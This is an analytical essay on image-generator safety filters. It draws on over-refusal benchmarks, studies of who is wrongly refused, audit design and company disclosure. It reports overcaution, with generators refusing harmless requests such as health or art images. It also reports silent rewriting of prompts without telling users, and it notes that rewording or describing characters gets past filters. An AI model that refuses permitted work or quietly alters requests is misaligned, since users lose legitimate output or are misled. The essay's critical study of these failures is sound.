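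The ChatGPT version illustrates the trade-off more fairly. The researchers suspect that it used the same filters as the developers' version, but with stricter settings. It gave safe results for another 15% of the harmful prompts and refused another 33% of the harmless ones.

Some refusals did not improve safety. For prompts about illegal activities, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless ones and only 67% of the harmful ones. It refused to design a video game scene in which the player plans heroin smuggling routes, but it drew men in a dim warehouse marking such routes on a map. FLUX1.1 Pro made the same kind of error more often. I doubt that either picture would help a smuggler much, but if a filter has to refuse one of them, it should refuse the warehouse scene.

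Copyright was the most debatable category when the researchers decided which prompts were harmless. They assumed that using protected material for education is fair use, but acknowledged that a company may prefer to avoid it altogether. When given to FLUX1.1 Pro, 24.5% of the supposedly harmless copyright prompts led to images that AI judges rated harmful. Either the prompts were riskier than they looked, or the judges applied a stricter copyright standard than the researchers did. Either way, some of the refusals that OVERT counts as mistakes are ones a studio's lawyer would support.

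All the generators in OVERT are now old, and a newer evaluation suggests that counting refusals may miss more of the problem than it used to. *A Safety Report*, a January 2026 assessment of seven AI models, compared Google's Nano Banana Pro with ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 on prompts from a safety test. Nano Banana Pro gave safe results 52% of the time and Seedream 40%. Seedream tended either to block a request or to let a very unpleasant picture through, while Nano Banana Pro often rewrote the prompt without telling the user.

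Silently rewriting a harmful request is often better than refusing it, because the user gets something usable. Rewriting a harmless request is a mistake, but neither OVERT nor OpenAI's old score would record it. A history teacher who asks for the trenches of 1916 and gets clean, healthy soldiers has a false picture of the war, whereas after a refusal she would at least have known that something was wrong.

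### Whose requests the filters refuse

An average also doesn't show how unevenly mistakes may fall on users. Suppose one request in a hundred comes from people who draw or teach with the nude figure, and a new safeguard wrongly refuses 30% of those requests and no others. The overall rate of mistaken refusals would rise by only 3 per thousand, the same increase as in OpenAI's real-world test.

There is good evidence that software misjudges nudity in art. Riccio, Hofmann and Oliver (2024), in *Exposed or Erased*, tested three programs that detect sexual images and interviewed artists whose work social media platforms had removed. The programs' accuracy varied with the gender of the person shown and the style of the work. They studied platforms that host pictures, but image generators use similar filters, so a painter planning a composition with a generator could meet the same errors before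 the picture exists.

Health education has a similar problem. For the *Guardian*, Mauro and Schellmann (2023) ran hundreds of photographs through image-checking tools from large technology companies. The tools tended to rate pictures of women as more sexually suggestive than comparable pictures of men. Microsoft's tool classified a US National Cancer Institute photograph of a clinical breast examination as explicitly sexual, with 82% confidence. A generator with a similar filter might refuse to illustrate a clinic's leaflet on breast cancer, though it would illustrate one on back pain.

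Some mistaken refusals that affect transgender and other non-cisgender people may begin in the image model. *Stereotypes and Smut* (Ungless, Ross and Lauscher, 2023) compared pictures that three generators made from prompts with and without terms for these identities. For some of the terms, the pictures were more sexualised, more stereotyped and less human. A filter that inspects finished pictures could then block a transgender woman's request for an ordinary portrait because the model had drawn her half-dressed, and the error message would wrongly imply that she had asked for something indecent.

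The researchers also surveyed and interviewed non-cisgender people, who mostly rejected simple filters as a solution. They wanted better training data, more control over the pictures and a say in how companies develop the models. Filters may appeal to companies because they are quicker to build, but blocking insulting pictures doesn't give people respectful ones.

Mack, Qadri and colleagues (2024), in *"They only care to show us the wheelchair"*, held focus groups with 25 disabled people, who found that image generators kept producing the same reductive images and that they had to experiment with prompts to get anything better. The study is mainly about bad pictures, not refusals, so it doesn't establish that filters refuse disabled people more often. But anyone who needs many attempts to get a decent picture of a prosthetic leg or a facial difference has more chances to set off a filter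 that mistakes it for an injury. This risk is plausible, and companies could easily measure it.

Image generators also sometimes refuse harmless prompts that merely mention a group of people. In OVERT's discrimination category, which consists of such prompts, FLUX1.1 Pro refused 34.5% and DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 28%. OVERT did not test the same prompts with the group removed, so it isn't clear how many of these refusals were caused by mentioning the group. Some probably were, since Jang's examples from OpenAI show that its model used to treat "more Asian" eyes as an insult.

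Journalists probably lose less than these groups, because many newsrooms already forbid realistic AI pictures of news events, such as a fake photograph of a bombing. Within journalism, mistaken refusals hurt illustrators and cartoonists, who need to depict violent or political subjects, and reporters who test whether a generator will make fakes. They hurt a small publication without an illustrator more than a large newspaper, which can commission the drawing.

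Users who are good at rewording prompts can avoid many mistaken refusals. Cheng and colleagues had Gemini rewrite harmless prompts about illegal activities, which cut the refusal rate of DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT from 74% to 3%. But only 44% of the new prompts kept the original meaning. Getting the right picture can therefore take several tries, and someone working in a second language, or a teacher with ten minutes before class, may settle for the wrong picture or give up.

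### Complaints and company policies

In *"I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy"*, Gao, Chen and colleagues at the University of Chicago (2025) compared the moderation policies of 14 online AI tools and studied Reddit discussions about such tools. The policies covered forbidden content at length but usually gave little detail about how the companies enforced the rules or how users could appeal. Reddit users reported that the systems often stopped malicious requests, but they also complained about harmless requests that failed and customer support that didn't help.

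The study is better evidence of the harm mistaken refusals do than of how common they are, which it can't establish because people rarely post on Reddit about getting the picture they asked for. A user who gets no explanation has to guess which word caused the refusal, and one who can't appeal can't get the mistake corrected for the next person. The company also learns little, because its records don't distinguish a user who gave up after a mistaken refusal from one who had bad intentions and decided against it.

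The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, assesses the same policies against human rights law. In *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2024), Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama found that major chatbot companies' rules on hate speech and misinformation were too vague and too broad by international standards, which require restrictions on speech to be clear, necessary and proportionate. They also gave the chatbots 140 prompts on controversial but lawful subjects, and the chatbots refused more than 40% of them. Every chatbot refused to write a post opposing transgender women's participation in women's sports, though most would write one supporting it. A 2025 sequel, *That Violates My Policies*, also examined AI laws in several countries.

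These tests involved text, so the 40% is not direct evidence about pictures. The standard is also demanding for a company, because international law restricts what governments may forbid, and a private firm has more freedom to decline work it dislikes. But the criticism of vagueness applies to companies' rules as well as governments'. If users can't tell from OpenAI's policy whether a joke about a bishop is allowed, they can't tell whether refusing it was a mistake, and OpenAI's staff may disagree about it too.

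The sports example also shows a harm that counting refusals would miss. If a generator draws placards for one side of a dispute and refuses them for the other, it favors the first side, even if its overall refusal rate is low. Many of the people affected never used the generator and saw only the placards it produced.

### When a lost joke is a fair price

Defenders of strict filters usually argue that blocking a joke does little harm compared with allowing an intimate deepfake. Someone whose joke is refused can think of another or draw it themselves, while a student depicted in a deepfake may have to change schools.

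That defence is strong when the same filter produces both outcomes. Suppose an intimate deepfake does 50 times as much harm as the loss of a harmless picture. The filter is then worth having if it prevents more than one deepfake for every 50 harmless pictures it blocks, even if most of its refusals are mistakes. On the testers' erotic prompts, OpenAI's language model prevented 8 more forbidden pictures per thousand and wrongly refused 28 more allowed requests. If the two figures share a total and most of those forbidden pictures showed real people, the model prevented far more harm than it caused, at the supposed ratio of 50 to 1.

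Refusals are harder to justify if users can easily go elsewhere. If nine out of ten people who want a deepfake get it from another generator, the filter prevents only a tenth of the harm, and it has to stop one attempt for every five harmless pictures it blocks to be worthwhile. A refusal may also send frustrated artists to generators with weaker safeguards. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large refused hardly any prompts in OVERT, whether harmless or harmful.

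The content of the forbidden pictures also matters. On the testers' violent, abusive or hateful prompts, OpenAI's language model prevented 38 more forbidden pictures and wrongly refused 122 more requests, a ratio of a little over three to one, almost the same as for erotic images. But this category ranges from threats against real people to gory scenes with invented ones. Three wrongful refusals are much easier to justify when they stop a death threat than when they stop a drawing of a zombie that was probably meant to look unpleasant.

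The comparison with deepfakes fails for pictures that hurt nobody. OpenAI could allow the sleepy saint without letting through any more fake nudes of classmates, because requests to undress a person have nothing to do with saints. The same is true of the public-domain Dracula that Sora refused to put in Paris. A company that cites deepfakes to defend its whole safety system is defending its weakest rules with the justification for its best ones.

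A mistaken refusal can also deprive people of more than a joke, contrary to what the defence assumes. A clinic that can't illustrate a breast examination may produce a leaflet that fewer patients understand. In the most serious category, child abuse imagery, a false alarm can do far more damage than a missing picture. In 2022 the *New York Times* reported on a father who had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals for a doctor. Google's software flagged the photographs as child abuse, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but he didn't get the account back.

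He had been using Google's ordinary photo storage. Image generators now scan uploads too. According to the GPT-4o card, OpenAI checks every uploaded picture against known abuse images and, when it confirms a match, reports the user and bans the account. It also uses a classifier to look for new abuse images, a harder task and the one Google's software got wrong. Scanning is still justified because the harm to children is severe. But a wrongly accused parent needs a person to appeal to, and many of the tools in the Chicago study did not explain how to reach one.

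## How can an outsider tell reputational filtering from harm reduction?

Users usually can't ask the company why it refused a request, and a company that did answer might leave out its least flattering reason. But outsiders can observe which pictures a generator refuses, when the refusals began and who can get them lifted. Six tests use this evidence. Any of them can mislead, and a refusal that serves more than one party may give mixed results, so it is best to use several tests.

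### Looking for a victim

If an outsider can name someone the picture would hurt and explain how, refusing to make it probably reduces harm. This is easy for a fake nude of a classmate but much harder for Dracula in Paris, which Sora refused to generate even though the character is in the public domain.

This test can miss harm spread across many people, such as the panic caused by a fake photograph of a bombing. Victims can also be too easy to find, because almost any picture could upset somebody. An outsider can check whether the generator allows other pictures that could cause the same harm. If a company refuses to generate a cartoon of a saint because it might provoke violence, but allows cartoons mocking football clubs with violent supporters, its explanation is doubtful.

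Refusing a harmless image may also be a mistake. In *The safety checks are a bit too strict*, a thread on a Google forum for developers, a user describes asking for a picture of a fictional woman in a T-shirt and shorts, laughing. Google's system returned only the code "IMAGE_OTHER". The user's app had made more than 300 character sheets, some showing women in bikinis, but it failed every time with one image of this woman. Two of the user's other apps accepted the same image. A picture of a woman laughing would hurt nobody and seems unlikely to embarrass Google, so the refusal was probably a mistake.

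### Changing the subject but not the scene

If a generator will draw one character at a picnic but not another, the picnic can't be the reason for the refusal. Gemini, for example, refused to draw Elsa but still drew Shrek.

A single comparison can mislead, because a generator may answer the same request differently on another day. ARY News' *Google blocks Disney-related prompts on Gemini and Nano Banana tools* reports that CNET asked for a happy cartoon mouse with yellow shoes and red shorts, without naming Mickey Mouse. Google's generator refused, citing "third-party content providers", although the earliest versions of Mickey are in the public domain. But a different reporter asked Gemini for Mickey by name and got an image of him. These attempts are too few to show whether Google meant to treat the requests differently.

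Fame also complicates the comparison. A studio's characters are usually better known than an independent artist's, so a filter may recognise them more reliably. With real people, fame can change the danger an image poses. A fake photograph of a president being arrested could deceive millions of voters. A similar fake of an unknown plumber could deceive only people who know him, though it might hurt him more. A rule that treats the president and the plumber differently may still be meant to prevent harm.

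### Permission and payment

If an owner's permission lifts a refusal, the refusal was probably protecting the owner's control. In December 2025, Android Authority noted that ChatGPT refused to draw copyrighted characters, but that OpenAI's new agreement would let it draw Disney's. This test is less useful for pictures of real people, because a person's consent can remove the harm itself, as when a picture that would have been humiliating becomes a shared joke.

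Scenario, a platform that offers many companies' generators, warns game studios in its *Content Policy & Copyright* that generators may refuse to draw a studio's own characters, because the generators' classifiers cannot distinguish licensed use from infringement. Such a refusal protects nobody, although the rule behind it is meant to protect owners. Scenario says verified owners can ask for help with these cases.

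A restriction is harder to interpret when customers can lift it by changing how they pay. In another forum thread, *Issue with LLM-specific metrics in Google Cloud Vertex AI Evaluation Framework*, a developer quoted a Google error message. According to the message, customers who wanted to remove automatic blocking from a text model could ask to join an approved list or switch to monthly invoiced billing. The billing option looks like selling an exemption from a safety rule, but it may also work partly as an identity check, because Google probably knows more about a business it invoices than about somebody with a credit card, and can more easily hold that business responsible.

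### What happened before the rule changed

When a company adds a restriction can show what it was reacting to. Google stopped Gemini from drawing people in 2024 after the public ridiculed its pictures, and it blocked Disney's characters after Disney's letter. But OpenAI announced Sora's consent rule for living people at launch, before users had made any embarrassing videos. That rule more likely came from OpenAI's own assessment of the danger, although the company could also have foreseen bad headlines.

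The order of events is less helpful when an injury, a news story and a legal threat happen at about the same time, as they did with Grok. A company may also learn from a headline that its product is hurting people, so a response to bad press can still be a sincere attempt to prevent harm.

The date may also be wrong. Scenario says the companies behind its generators change their policies without notice, so a refusal users discover in March could have begun in January. An outsider who sent the same prompts every day could date the change much more precisely. Sending them to a rival's generator as well would help show whether the whole industry had changed at once.

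### Which filters customers can relax

Companies are unlikely to let customers turn off a rule they consider essential. Google's documentation for businesses is useful here because it explains which filters customers can adjust. The table draws on Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* (text models), *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* (the image model Imagen), and pages on Gemini and video.

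| What the filter covers | Product | Can a customer relax it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content | Gemini (text) | Yes; off by default in newer models |
| Child sexual abuse material | Gemini | No |
| Sensitive personal information | Gemini (text) | No |
| Copyrighted content, which Google calls "recitation" | Gemini | No |
| Harmful pictures in general | Imagen | Yes, with three levels of strictness |
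| Pictures of adults and children | Imagen | Yes, customers choose whom to allow |
| Photorealistic celebrities | Google's video generator | Apparently only for approved projects |

For text, each adjustable filter gives a response two scores between 0 and 1, one for the probability that it is harmful and one for how severe the harm would be. Google sorts both scores into four levels, from negligible to high, and the customer chooses the level at which blocking starts. The strictest setting blocks a response if either score is rated low or above. The most lenient setting that still blocks anything does so only if at least one score is rated high.

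Google lets customers relax its filter for hatred but not its filters for child abuse or copyright. This doesn't show that it takes copyright as seriously as child abuse, or that it treats hatred as a matter of taste. Google's *Safety settings* gives the example of a customer who has good reason to relax a filter because they are writing video game dialogue, whereas no customer has a good reason to make child abuse imagery. Copyright involves a different problem, because a game company can accept a risk to its own reputation but cannot give permission on Disney's behalf.

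But a person who suffers harassment hasn't given permission either, and Google lets customers relax the harassment filter. The settings suggest that Google gives copyright owners a firmer guarantee than it gives victims of harassment. This evidence is limited because the model may decline a request even with the filters off, and a filter for copied text doesn't necessarily stop Gemini from drawing Elsa.

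Google Cloud's safety overview lists harmful content separately from "brand safety risks", which are risks to the customer's brand, such as a chatbot endorsing a competitor. Google suggests that customers handle these risks by instructing the model, for example not to answer questions about politics. Google evidently distinguishes reputational risk from harm, at least for its customers. A fixed filter against merely embarrassing subjects would suggest that Google was protecting its own reputation. Its documentation lists no such filter, though a general category called "Other" could include one.

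### Whether the refusal prevents anything

A refusal prevents little harm if the user can easily get the same picture elsewhere. *AnimalFarm* (2026), an audit of hateful pictures with human-like cartoon characters, compared several generators over three runs. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 produced a picture for 66.6% of the written requests, the lowest rate in the audit. Two open models that a refused user could have downloaded instead, Qwen-Image-2512 and Z-Image-Turbo, produced a picture every time, and at least 97% of their pictures were hateful.

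The refusals can still reduce harm, because many people won't bother to install another model. A bored teenager may give up, although an organised propagandist would not. When xAI tightened Grok's filters, users of deepfake forums complained, which suggests that they found the alternatives less convenient. To measure the effect properly, an outsider would need to know how many people switch to another generator after a refusal, and no company can see that in its own records.

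A refusal can also fail to prevent harm even though the company sincerely wanted to prevent it, so the company's next steps may reveal more about its motive. Once the user has gone elsewhere, a company that wants to prevent the injury still has a reason to report serious cases and warn other companies about new methods of abuse, while one that only wants to keep its name out of a scandal has nothing left to do.

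### A matched-prompt audit

Changing the subject of a scene gives much stronger evidence when an auditor does it hundreds of times. The auditor can use matched prompts, which are pairs of requests that differ in only one feature, such as who owns the character. In an invented example, an auditor writes two versions of each of 200 scenes, one naming a studio's character and the other an independent artist's. The generator refuses 160 of the studio prompts (80%) and 40 of the independent ones (20%), a difference of 60 percentage points.

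Some of that difference could be chance. If the auditor treats the two groups as independent samples, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 200) = 0.04

or 4 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 52 to 68 points.

The groups aren't independent, because each scene appears in both. If the generator also refused the studio version of all 40 scenes that it refused with an independent character, the interval would narrow slightly, to between 53 and 67. If it drew the studio version of all 40, the interval would widen to between 49 and 71. The conclusion is the same in both cases.

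Using too few characters is a more serious problem. Suppose each group contains only ten characters, with 20 scenes for each. A filter that works from a list of names will refuse nearly every scene with one character and hardly any with another, so the extra scenes add little information. If half of the variation in refusals came from the choice of character, 200 prompts would provide only as much information as about 19 independent ones, and the interval would run from roughly 35 to 85. The auditor should therefore add more characters before adding more scenes.

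A gap this large would show that protection depends on who owns the character. The scenes are the same, so violence, nudity and bad taste can't explain the gap. Nor can the existence of a copyright, because the independent artists own their characters too.

The audit would not reveal the company's motive. The company may fear a lawsuit from the studios, have a contract with them, or never have heard from the artists. Its filter may also be unable to recognise characters that appear in few pictures. The audit also would not show whether the law required any of the 160 refusals. Some of the refused pictures might have been lawful parodies, and some of the pictures the generator drew of the artists' characters might have infringed copyright.

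The auditor could rule out some of these explanations by adding famous characters that nobody owns, such as Sherlock Holmes, and obscure characters that studios own. If the generator refused to draw Holmes as often as Batman, its refusals would depend on fame. If it drew Holmes but refused to draw the obscure studio characters, its refusals would depend on ownership.

Other pairs of prompts can test for harm reduction and reputational filtering. To test for harm reduction, the auditor would keep the character and change the scene from a picnic to something degrading. OVERT, by Cheng and colleagues, similarly includes harmful counterparts to harmless prompts. To test for reputational filtering, the auditor could ask for Saint Peter and then an invented wizard asleep at the same gates, or for the same joke about the generator company's chief executive and an imaginary one. Refusing only the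 joke about the company's own chief executive would be hard to defend.

### Running the audit

Because a generator's answers vary, the auditor should send every prompt several times. Five runs would mean 2,000 requests. The auditor should average the runs for each prompt before comparing the two groups, because answers to the same prompt are not independent. Alternating between the groups helps ensure that if the company changes its filter halfway through, the change affects both about equally. Recording the date and the model's version makes it possible to repeat the audit later.

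Counting only refusals would miss silent rewriting. If the system changes "Batman" to "a man in a dark cape" without telling the user, the auditor gets a picture and may count the request as allowed. If 25 of the 40 studio pictures showed generic heroes, the generator would have drawn the requested character for only 15 of the 200 studio prompts.

An auditor can't always distinguish rewriting from a model's inability to draw something. In a study by Hoag and colleagues, the generators refused relatively few of the celebrity prompts, yet produced recognisable celebrities less often than any other kind of subject. The researchers suggest that developers may have removed celebrities from the training data or altered their faces, but also that the study's descriptions may have been too generic.

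Prompts meant as neutral comparisons can also mislead an auditor. In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024), He, Huang and colleagues found that "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario. An auditor who used an unnamed plumber for comparison might get a refusal because the model drew Mario and a filter blocked the image.

### Published audits

The audit by Hoag and colleagues comes closest to this design. Its simplest prompts all use the template "A depiction of" and vary only the subject and a note about its category and origin. But all 201 subjects were celebrities, logos or characters chosen as examples of intellectual property, so the audit had no comparison group of characters that nobody owned. The note about origin, such as "DC Comics", may also have triggered some filters.

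The researchers could not confirm why the generators refused a prompt. The companies' systems used a single error code for filtered content, whether the problem was copyright or violence. One Google model lacked even that code, so the researchers had to treat "unknown" errors as refusals. They had checked that their prompts contained nothing explicit, so intellectual property is the likely reason in most cases.

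*Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) tested whether Meta's image generator refused requests for sexualised pictures of girls at different rates when only the girl's race changed. The generator seemed less likely to refuse when the girl was Black, but the differences were not statistically significant. A real difference would be a serious failure to protect children equally.

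The researchers ran some prompts only 15 times, because Meta offered developers no official access to the generator and sending too many requests risked losing their unofficial access. With 15 runs per group, even 12 refusals in one group and 6 in the other would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06 on Fisher's exact test, which the researchers used). The study therefore neither establishes a racial difference nor rules out a large one.

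Researchers have run larger audits on text models. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) gave models the same prompts while changing the user's stated identity, and reports 706 prompts that models answered under some identities and refused under others. Some of these mixed results could be random, but across 4,248 responses to such prompts, the refusal rates for users who identified themselves as Black and as white differed by far more than chance would explain (z = 11.32, where anything above about 2 counts as significant).

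None of these audits tested studios' characters and independent artists' characters in the same scenes. An auditor with official access could do this in a few days, and the result would be more informative than most of the refusal screenshots that users post.

### What companies could disclose

Companies could answer many of these questions themselves. Google already gives developers more detail than most companies do. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* lists numerical codes for more than a dozen kinds of refusal, including hate, violence and "Third-party content". A developer who receives the third-party code at least knows that the refusal probably concerns somebody else's rights.

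According to Android Authority, Gemini's message about third-party content gave ordinary users a similar clue and instructions to edit the prompt. It did not identify the owner or the legal claim, so someone who wanted the 1928 version of Mickey Mouse could not point out that the copyright had expired. Google Cloud's list of codes for Gemini's image generation doesn't include a code for third-party content.

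Other parts of Google's system are harder to interpret. Imagen can give developers scores for how strongly a prompt relates to "Politics" or "Religion & Belief", but Google lists no refusal codes with those names. Google says that it does not filter on every subject it scores, and that it withholds the scores of some "internal sensitive safety filters". If a cartoon of a saint triggers the code "Other", the developer cannot tell whether religion was a factor.

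The reason for a refusal can also fail to reach the user when one company offers another's generator. Scenario says it has "no visibility" into why another company's generator rejected a particular prompt. It says its error messages vary from job to job because each is a short explanation based on the other company's answer. Sometimes the user sees only "An internal error occurred".

The most useful improvement would be for companies to state a reason for every refusal. A company could say whether it was following a law, respecting an objection from an owner or a depicted person, preventing an injury, or declining a picture it preferred not to make. Some refusals would need more than one reason. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires something similar when an online platform removes a user's post. The platform must tell the user whether it considers the post illegal or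 against its own rules, and which law or rule it relied on. This requirement probably does not cover a generator's refusal to make a picture.

If a company published separate counts of refusals under its legal, harm and brand rules, outsiders could see what its safety system mostly does. OpenAI's September 2026 system card doesn't allow this because it combines fake pictures of real people and religious satire in one category of test results. A company could also cheat by labelling every refusal as harm prevention. Matched prompts that differ only in who owns the character would help expose this, because a refusal that prevents harm should not depend on the owner.

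Companies should also publish rates of mistaken refusals for each kind of rule. A single average could hide a low rate for intimate deepfakes and a high rate for cartoons, or the reverse. Reviewers would need to check a random sample of refusals to calculate these rates. They should report separately how many of the refused requests the company's rules allowed and how many would have harmed nobody.

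Appeals would correct individual mistakes and help identify bad rules. If reviewers reversed 40% of appealed refusals, the share of mistakes among all refusals would probably be lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. But if reviewers reversed 60% of appealed refusals involving famous characters and 2% of those involving sexual pictures of real people, the company would know to fix the filter for famous characters first.

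Midjourney falls far short of this standard. In December 2025, Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) released its latest Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. Midjourney got 14 points, according to CRFM's *Midjourney Transparency Report*. The company earned one point for explaining that it enforces its rules through automatic blocking and bans, and another for listing forbidden uses. It earned none for enforcement statistics, a summary of user feedback or a policy on what its model may and may not produce.

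Many of the index's questions concern subjects other than refusals, such as training data and energy use, and Midjourney got a few of its 14 points from questions that did not apply to it, so the total is not a grade for its refusals. But the index would have given Midjourney a point for publishing the number of violations of each rule, and those numbers would help outsiders separate deepfakes from satire.

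Midjourney also makes independent audits difficult. It has no public interface for developers and forbids automated requests, so a researcher who used a program to send 400 matched prompts would break its rules. A researcher could type the prompts by hand, but entering each one five times would be slow, and Midjourney could still close the account. Stanford CRFM found no policy on whether Midjourney would take legal action against people who test its model in good faith.

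### Would detailed reasons help abusers?

Companies can object that giving detailed reasons for refusals would teach abusers how to avoid the filters. If a generator identifies the word that caused a refusal, a harasser can replace it and try again. Users do adapt this way. Scenario advises studios to describe their characters' appearance instead of naming them, because descriptions get past most filters that look for names. Its advice is for people who own the characters, but a harasser could use the same method.

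This objection is stronger when the stated reason is more precise. Revealing the exact trigger word or the filter's score would help someone trying to get a forbidden picture. Telling a harasser that the picture would show a real person undressed without her consent would not help, because the harasser already knows that. Companies could give everyone the general reason and share the more sensitive details only with approved auditors.

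The objection is very weak against publishing quarterly totals, which don't help anyone rewrite a prompt. It is also weak against admitting that a refusal reflects the company's taste, because evading a rule of that kind, such as one against mild religious jokes, does little harm.

Companies may also have a legal reason to stay vague. Disney and Universal have used Midjourney's filters for nudity and violence as evidence that it could block their characters. If a company published how often it recognised and refused requests for Elsa, Disney could use those figures to argue that the company could have blocked the images of her it did generate. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by preventing copyright owners from using published refusal counts to prove liability. Studios would probably oppose that because it would make their lawsuits harder to win.
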